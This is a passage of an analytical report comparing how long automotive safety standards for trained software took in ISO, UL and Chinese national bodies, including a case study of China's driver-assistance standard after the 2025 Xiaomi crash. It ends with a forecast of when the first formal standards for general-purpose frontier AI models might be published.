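| Omoda & Jaecoo | Certificate | ISO/PAS 8800 | AI development | By August 2026 |
| Mobileye | Certificate | ISO 21448 | Development of emergency braking | October 2026 |

Future Transport News' *ISO 26262 certification for EasyMile* reports that the shuttle maker's certificate covers work up to ASIL D, the strictest level. The table lists nobody on the basis of an obligation, since supply contracts are seldom public and the laws on automated driving rarely require manufacturers to conform to these standards. Perforce's figures suggest that this is the most misleading gap, because many suppliers bound by contract never announce it. Certificates are easy to find because both the holder and the certifier benefit from publicity. Most of the ISO/PAS 8800 certificates went to Chinese firms, but this count relies on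 press releases, so it can't establish that Chinese firms use the document more.

### How much time uptake adds

The first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate for a process came four and a half months after the standard was published, and the first for a component came after almost 15 months. Deep networks had reached customers in October 2015, nine and a half years before the first certificate of either kind.

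Common use is much harder to date. The best guide is ISO 21448, the most recent full standard on a related subject. Most of Perforce's respondents apparently had it in their process in late 2024, about two and a half years after its publication, but most did not in late 2025, nearly three and a half years after publication. If ISO/PAS 8800 spread at the same pace, it would come into common use around mid-2027 based on the 2024 survey, or after May 2028 based on the 2025 survey. Adding the five to seven years that Mobileye usually needed to bring a product into series cars gives 2032 to 2035 or later. This is a rough guess, because the two survey samples differ and the development time was reported more than a decade ago.

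Adoption is also likely to be slow. MSP Channel's *Software central to automotive development* reports an earlier Perforce survey in which 30% of developers named safety as their leading concern. Of these, 47% (about 14% of the whole sample) worried most about how hard and time-consuming it is to meet every requirement of ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 adds dataset analyses and monitoring to that work. In March 2026, *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program*, on the trade blog Embedded Computing Design, claimed that most engineering teams were only beginning to understand what the document meant for their next product.

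A firm can also have good reasons to wait. A carmaker halfway through a five-year project when the second edition of ISO 26262 came out had no duty to start again, and under ISO (2018) it could tailor the safety work for later alterations to the change being made. Since the successor to ISO/PAS 8800 is already under way, a company might reasonably put off an expensive audit until it knows what the new text requires. But most of the work, such as checking whether the training images lack wheelchair users, would be useful under either edition.

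Other evidence suggests that firms start earlier than their announcements indicate. On 2 January 2025, 20 days after ISO/PAS 8800 was published, the American accreditation body ANAB (2025) already listed it among the documents that NVIDIA's laboratory could inspect against. The laboratory must have prepared with a draft. MUNIK can hardly have set up a new process and passed an audit in 138 days without one either. Researchers also worked from a draft of the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448. Two months before ISO published the final text, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* described it as a "candidate standard" and used its process for a pedestrian emergency braking system.

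Contracts can then spread a standard quickly. A carmaker can require 20 suppliers of components that use AI to follow ISO/PAS 8800, and those suppliers may use the same process for their other customers. A supplier such as Mobileye, whose detectors go into many brands, can affect all of them by changing one training process. Surveys that give every respondent equal weight miss this effect.

### Whether a certificate shows that a car is safe

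A process certificate can't show that a particular detector works well. Suppose two teams in a certified company each set a target miss rate for pedestrians, justify it and test against it. One team chooses one miss in 20,000 encounters, the other chooses one in 2,000, and the auditor accepts both arguments. Both detectors come from the same certified process, but at those rates the second would miss ten times as many pedestrians as the first.

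The certifiers' independence is limited too. SGS says its experts helped write ISO/PAS 8800, and it sells training and consulting on safety standards as well as audits. Helping to draft a standard gives an auditor a better understanding of the text, but also a stake in the standard's success. By August 2025 SGS had issued more than 800 certificates for ISO 26262, SOTIF and related standards, so certification was already a substantial business before ISO/PAS 8800.

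Process audits are still useful. ISO wrote some of ISO 26262's requirements to show what an organisation can do, separately from the requirements for the product. An auditor can discover that nobody checks the labels on training images, a fault that could affect every detector the company makes. A process certificate also stays relevant through software updates, as long as the company keeps to the process. If the company retrains its detector every month, a certificate for one version describes the car for only a month.

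Testing detectors from certified and uncertified firms on the same encounters would provide better evidence. Even then, careful firms may be more likely to seek certificates, so a better score would not prove that the audit had caused it. Comparing a firm's miss rates before and after it adopted the standard would help, but firms seldom publish them.

TÜV SÜD acknowledges that few established procedures turn tests of AI into evidence that a certifier can use with statistical confidence. It has partnered, initially for machinery, with the software company QuantPi, whose platform estimates an AI system's performance with stated confidence limits. TÜV SÜD has a commercial interest in presenting this as the answer, but the method addresses a real weakness of process audits. The platform doesn't need access to the training data, so it could measure how often a detector misses wheelchair users,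 but it wouldn't show whether the supplier had ever checked its training images for them. A carmaker that wants to know both has to ask for an audit of the data work and for test results on the version it will install.

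## China's state-led standards compared

In most countries a carmaker follows a safety standard because a customer asks for it. China's government can make a standard compulsory for every new car, and it plans such standards years ahead. If ISO was slow mainly because nobody was in charge, China should have been much faster.

### How the state plans and issues standards

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology plans a family of standards for connected and automated vehicles. The national automotive standards committee, TC114 (全国汽车标准化技术委员会), organises the drafting, and the market regulator and the standards administration approve and issue the standards. A standard's prefix shows its force. GB standards are mandatory, GB/T standards are recommended, and GB/Z documents only give guidance. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial list compiled with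 help from language models and experts in China, nobody may produce, sell or import a product that fails a GB standard. The ministry enforces this by keeping non-compliant cars out of the catalogue of models that firms may build.

Companies help civil servants write China's standards. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, the main drafters of the 2026 standard on automated driving included 18 vehicle manufacturers, among them BYD, Geely and Xiaomi. Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Nissan and Volkswagen also took part, as did companies belonging to Huawei and Baidu.

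The ministry and the standards administration published their first plan for these standards in 2018. It called for more than 30 key standards by 2020 and more than 100 by 2025, when they were supposed to support highly automated driving. The 2023 edition kept the figure of 100 for 2025 but aimed only at driver assistance and the general functions of automated driving. It added a target of more than 140 by 2030. A third edition went out for comment in October 2026.

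China largely achieved the 2023 plan's aim for 2025, because recommended standards on both subjects existed by the end of 2024. It missed the more ambitious 2018 aim, at least if supporting highly automated driving includes binding safety requirements, which came only in July 2026. The numerical targets are less informative, because a standard on dashboard symbols counts as much toward the total as one on whether a car can drive safely.

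### The main documents

| Standard | Subject | Issued | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 34590 | National version of ISO 26262 | 2022 (revised edition) | Yes |
| GB/T 43267 | National version of ISO 21448 | 2023 | Yes |
| GB 44495, GB 44496 and GB 44497 | Cybersecurity, software updates, and data recording for automated driving | 23 August 2024 | From 1 January 2026 |
| GB/T 44721 | Automated driving systems, general requirements | 29 September 2024 | From 29 September 2024 |
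| GB 47955 | Driver assistance at level 2 | 27 June 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| GB 44721 | Automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4 | 30 July 2026 | From 1 July 2027 |

As of late November 2026, the two newest standards are final but not yet binding. GB 44721 will replace the recommended standard with the same number.

China does not seem to have issued UL 4600 as a national standard. In June 2023, UL Standards & Engagement reported that China was adopting it as one. More than three years later, *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* does not identify any issued national standard as a version of UL 4600, although it names the ISO standards from which several others were adopted. Its list is selective, so an adoption could be missing.

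China's mandatory standard GB 44721 adopts the idea of a safety case. It requires manufacturers to keep a safety file, which inspectors check for completeness and robustness, according to a ministry statement carried by the state broadcaster (央视新闻, *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布*, 2026). The safety file may have come from the UN's global rules rather than UL 4600, since those rules also require a safety case and the ministry says China led their drafting.

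### Ten months or two and a half years

The driver assistance standard, GB 47955, has the best-documented history. TC114 described the work up to September 2025 in an explanation of its consultation draft, 全国汽车标准化技术委员会's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025). The remaining dates come from later announcements.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Discussions on the project begin | January 2024 |
| First of nine project meetings | 28 February 2024 |
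| First complete draft | April 2025 |
| Track tests of the draft's requirements | June and July 2025 |
| Formal registration and consultation draft | About 5 September 2025 |
| Final week of public comment | 16 to 22 April 2026 |
| Issue | 27 June 2026 |

The Chinese standard took just under ten months from registration to issue, compared with 39 months for ISO/PAS 8800 and more than 52 for ISO/TS 5083. Its registration date is an estimate, based on another project with a plan number only ten higher.

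Most of that apparent advantage comes from counting time from registration, which happened later in China's process. China registered the project after the committee had a complete draft and had tried it out on six car models, whereas ISO registers a project before writing the text. Counted from January 2024, GB 47955 took about two and a half years, still at least nine months less than ISO/PAS 8800. The true gap is probably wider, since ISO's figure leaves out the work its experts did before registration.

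Other Chinese projects follow the same pattern. The standards administration assigned a number to a mandatory standard on automated parking on 25 May 2026 and had released it for public consultation by 9 October. The project is planned to take 18 months, half of ISO's limit. Differences in record-keeping partly explain why Chinese committees appear, in official project records, to write standards two or three times as fast as ISO's.

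The ministry says only that drafting of GB 44721 began in 2025, so the work took between seven and 19 months. The committee could build on the existing recommended version. The two versions came 22 months apart, compared with just over seven years for the first two editions of ISO 26262. UL revised UL 4600 after 23 months and again after another 12, so a standard can be revised quickly without a ministry.

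China also saved time by starting from existing international rules. The team behind GB 47955 spent its first months checking which clauses of UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, a laboratory could measure and which needed a review of documents. The UN had published that regulation in March 2024, according to the ministry statement in 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The work of agreeing on what such rules should cover was therefore done in Geneva, and the Chinese figures don't include it.

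China has not always been quick to adopt international standards. It took between six and 18 months to issue its version of ISO 21448, but at least three years to issue its version of the second edition of ISO 26262. In October 2025, it issued an identical version of the 2021 international standard on vehicle cybersecurity engineering. The Chinese versions are recommended standards, and they do not add the requirements for training data that the ISO texts lack.

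### After the Xiaomi crash

Three people died on the night of 29 March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province. The car had been travelling at 116 km/h with navigation-assisted driving on, a level 2 function that follows a route and changes lanes. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. By Xiaomi's account, the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car, and the driver took over seconds before it hit the barrier at about 97 km/h.

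On 16 April, 18 days later, the ministry summoned carmakers and told them to test their systems thoroughly, state the systems' limits clearly and stop exaggerating in advertisements. Five days after that, representatives of the drafting companies met in Tianjin and spent nine days turning a partial text into the first complete draft of GB 47955. By comparison, the nine project meetings of the previous 13 months had lasted 15 days in total.

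This is better evidence of a crash speeding up a standard than anything in the records of ISO or UL, but it isn't conclusive. The committee had finished version 0.8 of its draft after a meeting on 12 and 13 March, before the crash, and a long writing session would have been a natural next step anyway. The National Technical Committee of Auto Standardization mentions a series of accidents that had caused wide public concern, but doesn't name them. The ministry was also already tightening its supervision, having issued a notice on approvals, recalls and software updates for such cars a month before the crash.

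The contents are just as hard to interpret. The September 2025 draft requires a car to approach roadworks by day and by night without hitting anything, and this scenario is close to that of the Anhui crash. The committee used typical accidents as one source for its tests. If version 0.8 had no such test, the committee probably added it because of the crash. But roadworks are an obvious hazard for this kind of system, and the drafters had been discussing test scenarios since early 2024.

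The project was already more than a year old when the crash happened. GB 47955 came out 15 months after the crash and binds the first new models 21 months after it. Underwriters Laboratories started UL 4600 from nothing and published it 24 months after the Tempe crash. As in the United States, the fastest response came from a regulator using powers it already had.

A second fatal crash, in October 2025, shows what the rules might change. A Changan car with driver assistance switched on hit a broken-down lorry trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi province, killing a family of three. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds and that the car failed to detect the trailer.

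Under the draft published the month before, the car would have had five seconds to prompt the driver to hold the wheel, or ten if a camera confirmed that the driver was watching the road. A stronger warning could have come up to ten seconds later, possibly after the crash. If the driver was also looking away, the car would have had to give a warning about that within five seconds, a stronger one within eight and a demand to take control within thirteen. That might have made the driver look up, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the car. These warnings also would not have addressed the car's failure to detect the trailer.

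### When the rules bind

By the first half of 2026, 70% of new passenger cars in China had level 2 driver assistance and more than 30% had navigation-assisted driving, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). No mandatory standard on the safety of these systems was yet in force. China issued binding requirements at least five years and five months after XPeng released navigation-assisted driving to its customers in January 2021. It was quicker to set standards for level 3. It gave its first conditional approvals, to two models, in December 2025, after issuing the recommended standard and about seven months before issuing the mandatory one.

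The consultation draft of GB 47955 proposed to phase in its requirements:

| Requirements | New models | Models already approved |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except data recording | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Everything | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

The committee based its decision on how long carmakers need to make changes, which it estimated at three months to a year for software and about two years for added hardware such as a data recorder. On this schedule, every model in production would have to comply five years after the first discussions, and cars already sold would stay as they are.

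Compliance dates can also slip. The standards on cybersecurity and software updates took effect on 1 January 2026, but an amendment four weeks later limited them to vehicle types whose makers apply for approval on or after 1 July.

A mandatory standard still has the great advantage that nobody can ignore it. Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, told City News Service that the new standards draw "a hard red line" against selling a car first and adding driving functions later. He said any update that affects automated driving will have to go through safety validation, including road tests. This would be a large change for companies that release new software every month. His claim that the requirement eliminates the risk of such updates is too strong, because the tests can miss mistakes.

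Carmakers' legal responsibility for crashes at levels 3 and 4 will depend more on legislation and the courts than on the standards, although the same article reports that the standards will make them bear some of it. A draft revision of the road traffic law would make manufacturers responsible for traffic violations while the automated system is driving. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court confirmed that victims can claim compensation from producers for defective vehicles. A GB standard does not itself determine who pays, but a court could use failure to meet one as evidence of a defect.

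The government evidently doesn't assume that carmakers will comply on their own. In August 2026, four agencies began a year of inspections that cover, among other things, whether firms have adequately tested their driver assistance and whether their advertising matches what the cars can do.

### What the tests show about trained software

GB 47955 mostly regulates what the car does on the road. Its consultation draft gives a formula for the gap a car must leave when it changes lanes in front of faster traffic:

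*S* = (*u* − *v*)*t* + (*u* − *v*)² / (2 × 3) + *v* × 1

Here *v* is the car's speed and *u* the speed of the vehicle coming up behind, both in metres per second. That vehicle has *t* seconds before it must brake, slows by at most 3 metres per second squared, and ends up one second behind the car. The drafters allow a *t* of 0.4 seconds if the car has tracked the other vehicle for at least a second, and require 1.4 seconds otherwise. For a car at 80 km/h and a vehicle behind at 120 km/h, the gap is 47 metres with early detection and 58 metres without. As under the UN's lane-keeping rules, a carmaker with a weak detector therefore has to accept tighter limits on what its car may do.

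The draft's track tests are demanding in some ways. Most take place at the highest speed the driver can set, so a company can't sell a system for 120 km/h and have it tested at 60. The obstacles include an overturned car, a child who steps out from behind a vehicle, and a cardboard box. But the draft requires only one run of each of its 46 track tests and 16 additional night tests. A system with a 1% chance of failing each test would have about a 54% chance (0.99⁶²) of passing all 62.

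Carmakers also know the scenarios in advance and can tune their software to them. The road test makes that harder, but it lasts only 72 hours for each type of road. A test with no dangerous errors shows, with 95% confidence, only that such errors happen less than about once every 24 hours.

Inspectors also review documents. The draft goes further than ISO 26262 by setting safety goals and integrity levels itself instead of leaving each company to derive its own. Carmakers must submit ten kinds of document, including a hazard analysis and an outline of the software architecture, but none is an analysis of the training data. Inspectors can check on a test track whether a car stops for a child, but they can't tell from the required documents whether the training images included wheelchair users.

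In 2023, a year before ISO/PAS 8800, the China Society of Automotive Engineers published voluntary standards on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) of perception systems. On 10 November 2026, TC114's subcommittee on connected vehicles released six drafts on AI in vehicles for comment. One covers how to develop end-to-end models, and another covers how to test systems built on them. ISO/PAS 8800 gives little detail on either subject. Judging by their plan numbers, the projects were about six months old. All six are GB/Z documents, so carmakers won't have to follow them even when they are final.

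## What the automotive record predicts for frontier AI

The forecast for frontier AI starts from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 led for almost a year on the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from the results of more than 50 tests of language models. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would move the dates below about four months earlier.

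The forecast's end point is the first published standard with requirements for general-purpose models. Such a standard might specify how a developer must check whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. A standard for every organisation that uses AI doesn't count, just as ISO 26262 didn't count for trained detectors.

| Lag in the car record | Length | Same lag counted from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
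| Trained pedestrian detector to ISO/PAS 8800 | 14 years 7 months | October 2037 |
| Deep networks to ISO/PAS 8800 | 9 years 2 months | May 2032 |
| Deep networks to UL 4600 | 4 years 6 months | September 2027 |
| Public driverless service to ISO/PAS 8800 | 4 years 2 months | May 2027 |

The earliest and latest dates are ten years apart. The second row is the best match because deep networks in cars and GPT-4 both reached ordinary customers when no standards project covered them. If frontier AI followed the same path, a standards project would start in February 2029, 71 months after GPT-4, and finish 39 months later.

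### How many models a drafting period spans

Models will keep changing while a committee writes. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took first place on its index from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, through June 2026. That is 17 changes in about 28 months, or 0.61 a month:

39 months × 0.61 ≈ 24 changes

13 months × 0.61 ≈ 8 changes

A project as long as ISO/PAS 8800 would therefore span about 24 changes of leading model, and one as long as UL 4600 would span about eight. The median lead of roughly seven weeks gives the same results. The estimate for UL 4600 counts only the 13 months after a draft was finished. Counted from the first talks, the work took 23 months, or about 14 changes.

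The calculation assumes that the recent pace continues. The pace was slower before, and the lead changed only 17 times in the 39 months after GPT-4's release because GPT-4 itself led for 352 days. The calculation also treats every change as equally important. Epoch AI counts any gain in the estimated score, even one within the margin of error, and its periodic recalculations can shift past scores slightly. If a new leader does the same things slightly better than the old one, a committee may not have to revise its standard.

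Measuring the size of the gains avoids part of this problem. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 39 months would add about 45 points, and 13 months would add about 15. For comparison, GPT-5.5 Pro, which led in June 2026, scored about 25 points higher than o1-mini, which took the lead in September 2024.

Changes in how people use the models matter most to a standard. Schlenoff, in slides for an ANSI summit in July 2026, dates chatbots to late 2022, assistants built into everyday software to 2023, and agents that carry out multi-step tasks to 2024 and 2025. A person approves each move an assistant makes, but an agent can act without waiting for instructions. Cars took at least 14 years to go from trained classifiers through deep networks to end-to-end driving. A 39-month standards project on chatbots that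 started in late 2022 would have finished in early 2026, after agents had arrived. By then, a requirement to review each answer before anyone acts on it would have been as hard to apply to agents as branch coverage is to an end-to-end car.

### What standards bodies have published since GPT-4

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, came out in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4, so work on it almost certainly began before GPT-4's release. The standard is general enough that a car brand and an AI laboratory can both be certified to it.

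Europe is a better test because its AI Act relies on standards. The act sets duties for high-risk AI, including systems used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A company that conforms to a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume it meets the corresponding legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard has this effect only after the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

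The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, with a deadline of April 2025. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. They then agreed that if a draft passes its enquiry, they can skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure.

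The first of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). That was 38 months after the request, while ISO/PAS 8800 took 39 months to draft. The two periods start from different events, so the close match is partly luck, but a legal deadline evidently didn't make the European committee much faster than ISO's. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. EN 18286 apparently didn't use the shortcut, since the catalogue record for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June.

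The other standards are further behind. The draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to enquiry in May 2026. So did *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, eight months after the due date in its record, and *prEN 18229-1*, on keeping logs, 15 months after its due date. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents from the committee and 35 under development. The 18 include Technical Reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, so the total is a poor measure of progress on high-risk AI.

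Lawmakers responded by delaying the duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which was published in July and amends the act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products, and explains that the delay allows time to finish the standards. By contrast, most of the laws on automated driving took effect without waiting for ISO's requirements on learned components. An approval authority can question a carmaker about its evidence when no standard exists, but the many firms that provide high-risk AI probably need to know in advance what will count as compliance.

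### What fills the gap for general-purpose models

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, without harmonised standards. By October 2026, 43 months after GPT-4's release, the Commission had not requested any. It points developers to a 2025 code of practice, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to such standards. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the code doesn't give a presumption of conformity.

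The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how the code requires developers to divide responsibility for the most serious risks within a company. Developers must assign risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and describe the arrangement in a company safety framework. The document interprets these provisions and offers a detailed checklist, because the division of responsibilities needed the most clarification. ISO is similarly preparing a Technical Report on how to apply ISO/PAS 8800. Both original texts were flexible. Instructions for the code followed more than a year later, and those for ISO/PAS 8800 are still to come.

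A developer could go beyond a framework and write a safety case for a particular model. The developer might claim that the model won't give a novice usable help with a chemical weapon, and cite chemists' failed attempts to get such help. If all the chemists wrote in English, a reviewer could ask what happens in other languages, which is the same kind of objection as pointing out that umbrellas were missing from the shuttle's recordings. The reviewer would have nothing so specific to challenge if the company had only promised "thorough testing" in a framework.

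In the United States, NIST, the federal standards institute, is trying to speed up the start of the process. It writes "zero drafts" with public input and plans to hand them to standards bodies as proposals. The project began in March 2025, and the first full public draft, on documenting models and datasets, appeared in July 2026. The second, on testing, is still an outline. UL 4600 had a complete draft less than a year after the first talks, so NIST has been slower so far, although its wider consultation might save time later. No consensus standards exist yet for agents, according to Schlenoff's slides.

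| AI document | Closest car document | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisational requirements of ISO 26262 | It applies in every industry |
| EN 18286 | The organisational requirements of ISO 26262 | Conformity has a legal effect |
| EU code of practice | ISO/PAS 8800 in purpose, UL 4600 in form | It is a compliance tool that regulators recognise |
| Company safety frameworks | The 2019 white paper on automated driving | Each company writes its own |
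| NIST's draft on documentation | UL 4600's draft of March 2019 | No standards body has adopted it yet |

The code is the most important of these for the forecast. Like a PAS, it gives developers something to follow until a full standard exists. But ISO must replace a PAS within six years or let it lapse, whereas a standard to succeed the code depends on a request that the Commission hasn't made. If developers and regulators find the code good enough, that request could take longer. The car white paper and the report that followed it were also useful in the meantime, yet ISO took 70 months after the white paper to publish requirements.

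### Reasons to expect a longer lag

A general-purpose model has no fixed operational design domain. Hawkins could specify the signs that a stop-sign detector would meet in Britain, but nobody can list everything people will ask a language model. The car record supports the concern that such a broad domain is hard to standardise. The UN's R157 began with slow motorway traffic, and ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on the aims of language models that control vehicles. A committee could similarly start with one danger, such as cyberattacks, which would let it publish sooner but cover less.

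AI also lacks an agreed measure of failure like crashes per mile. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers in a million independent test conversations. With 95% confidence, its rate of dangerous answers is below about three in a million. If people held 100 million similar conversations with it a day, it could still give up to about 300 dangerous answers. Attackers would also rephrase their requests until something worked, so the true figure could be higher. A committee might struggle to agree on an acceptable rate.

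A committee can publish a standard without a good measure, though. UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 both leave most numbers to developers, although their committees could have used crash statistics. For frontier AI, the lack of a good measure would probably weaken the published standard more than it would delay publication, because assessors would have little basis for rejecting a developer's own limit.

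Faster change is a stronger reason to expect delay. Counting the 24 changes of leading model exaggerates the problem, but products did move from chatbots to agents within about three years. Carmakers had used deep networks for nine years before Tesla offered end-to-end software, yet ISO published its first requirements only in the year that software arrived. A committee on frontier AI can keep its text relevant for longer by stating goals, since a goal such as preventing unauthorised access to computers applies to both chatbots and agents. But its members may still reopen the draft whenever a new kind of product appears.

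The lack of an old committee to extend is a weak reason to expect frontier AI standards to start late. ISO and the IEC already have a joint committee on AI, which published ISO/IEC 42001, and Europe has the committee behind EN 18286. An old committee also doesn't guarantee a quick start. ISO's experts on functional safety for cars had been meeting for ten years when deep networks reached customers, and ISO registered the AI project 71 months after that. UL had no committee for UL 4600, so it assembled a panel. For AI, the larger risk may be that the European committee is too busy, since it already has 35 documents under development.

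### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

Only a few companies build the most capable models, and OpenAI made five of the six with the longest leads on Epoch AI's index. In principle, these companies could agree on requirements faster than the car industry, which has many manufacturers and suppliers. But the first deep networks in series cars came from one supplier and one carmaker, and that didn't lead to an early standard. The eleven companies' white paper on automated driving probably didn't bring ISO's requirements forward either.

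A small group can also raise doubts about who is writing the rules. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, warns that staff of large technology companies have disproportionate influence, while charities, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the time and money to take part. A complaint to the European Ombudsman questioned the transparency of the European bodies and the range of experts on their AI committee. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Addressing these concerns is worthwhile but may take time.

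Political attention came much earlier for AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and requested standards for high-risk systems two months after GPT-4. In cars, a standards project took almost six years to start. Politicians can therefore shorten the start lag considerably, but the 38 months of work on EN 18286 suggest that they do less to speed up drafting. For general-purpose models, the start lag hasn't shortened in Europe, because lawmakers wrote the duties and the Commission then relied on a code of practice.

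Codes of practice can be adopted without votes by national standards bodies, and the EU's code for general-purpose AI came out less than three years after GPT-4. UL 4600 was also developed outside ISO's system, and it came out more than four years before ISO/PAS 8800. This pattern is the best-supported reason to expect some usable rules early. It gives less reason to expect regular updates, since UL 4600 had no new edition for more than three years after March 2023.

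AI tools might also help committees write. Guidance that IEC and ISO issued in 2026 allows experts to use tools licensed by the two organisations to edit draft text, translate it and record meetings. Experts may not put draft text into AI tools they acquired themselves, or use AI as a substitute for attending meetings or making decisions. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) adds that some standards bodies are combining AI with faster review procedures.

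The car record gives a rough limit on how much time AI could save in developing standards. Writing and commenting took 30 of the 39 months for ISO/PAS 8800. If AI had cut those 30 months by a third, the project would have taken 29 months, and the lag from October 2015 would have fallen from 110 months to 100. That is a saving of 9%, far less than an earlier start could have saved. Even a cut of a third is optimistic if members spend much of the time settling disagreements.

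### How much one industry can show

The forecast is based on a single industry, and people study car standards partly because they came late. This selection biases the forecast towards late dates. If cars and frontier AI were two random draws from the same pool of technologies, the lag for AI would be equally likely to be longer or shorter than the nine years for cars. But if someone had picked cars because they had the longest lag of four industries, the chance that a fifth industry drawn from the same pool would have an even longer lag would be only one in five.

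As with cars, the length of the AI lag also depends on where the count begins and ends. The lag was under three years if the EU code qualifies as a standard, but it has barely begun if the count starts with the arrival of agents.

The Commission's document on risk responsibilities offers some support for comparing AI with older industries, because it relates the code's measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries. The comparison makes sense for management, because any company needs to decide who can stop a dangerous product. It is less convincing for testing, where the lack of a fixed operating domain matters more. ITU argues that traditional procedures, which it says often take 18 to 36 months, can't keep up with AI. If standards bodies change their procedures in response, past drafting times will be a poor guide to future ones. So far, EN 18286 has taken more than 36 months.

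NIST says people want AI standards quickly but also want contributions from many kinds of experts who don't usually write standards, and it considers these demands especially hard to meet together. This is a further difficulty for any attempt to copy UL 4600, which UL drafted quickly by relying on a small team. A frontier AI draft from an equally small team, particularly one from the laboratories, might meet much more opposition.

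### Dates that will test the forecast

A repeat of the car record would put the first standard for general-purpose models in May 2032. That looks somewhat late, because political attention should shorten the wait for a project to start. If the Commission requests standards in 2027 and the work again takes 38 months, the first will appear between March 2030 and February 2031, so the best guess is 2030. A small group working at UL's pace from January 2027 could publish by December 2028.

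A document counts only if it comes from a recognised standards body, names general-purpose models in its scope and contains requirements that developers must meet. A company framework, a code or a Technical Report would not qualify.

| Date | Event to check | How it bears on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2027 | Planned publication of the European standard on AI cybersecurity | On time would mean about eight months from enquiry to publication. ISO 21448's pace would put it after mid-July 2027 |
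| 30 May 2027 | Planned publication of the European standard on AI logs | A long delay would suggest that European drafting isn't speeding up |
| End of 2027 | Commission request for standards on general-purpose models | A request would make 2030 or early 2031 realistic |
| 2 December 2027 | Start of the first postponed duties for high-risk AI | Another postponement for lack of standards would favour a later date |
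| End of 2028 | First qualifying standard for general-purpose models | Publication by then would show that the forecast was too pessimistic |
| February 2029 | First standards project on general-purpose models | If no body has started one, AI will have a longer start lag than cars |
| May 2032 | First qualifying standard for general-purpose models | If none exists, AI will have a longer coverage lag than deep networks in cars |
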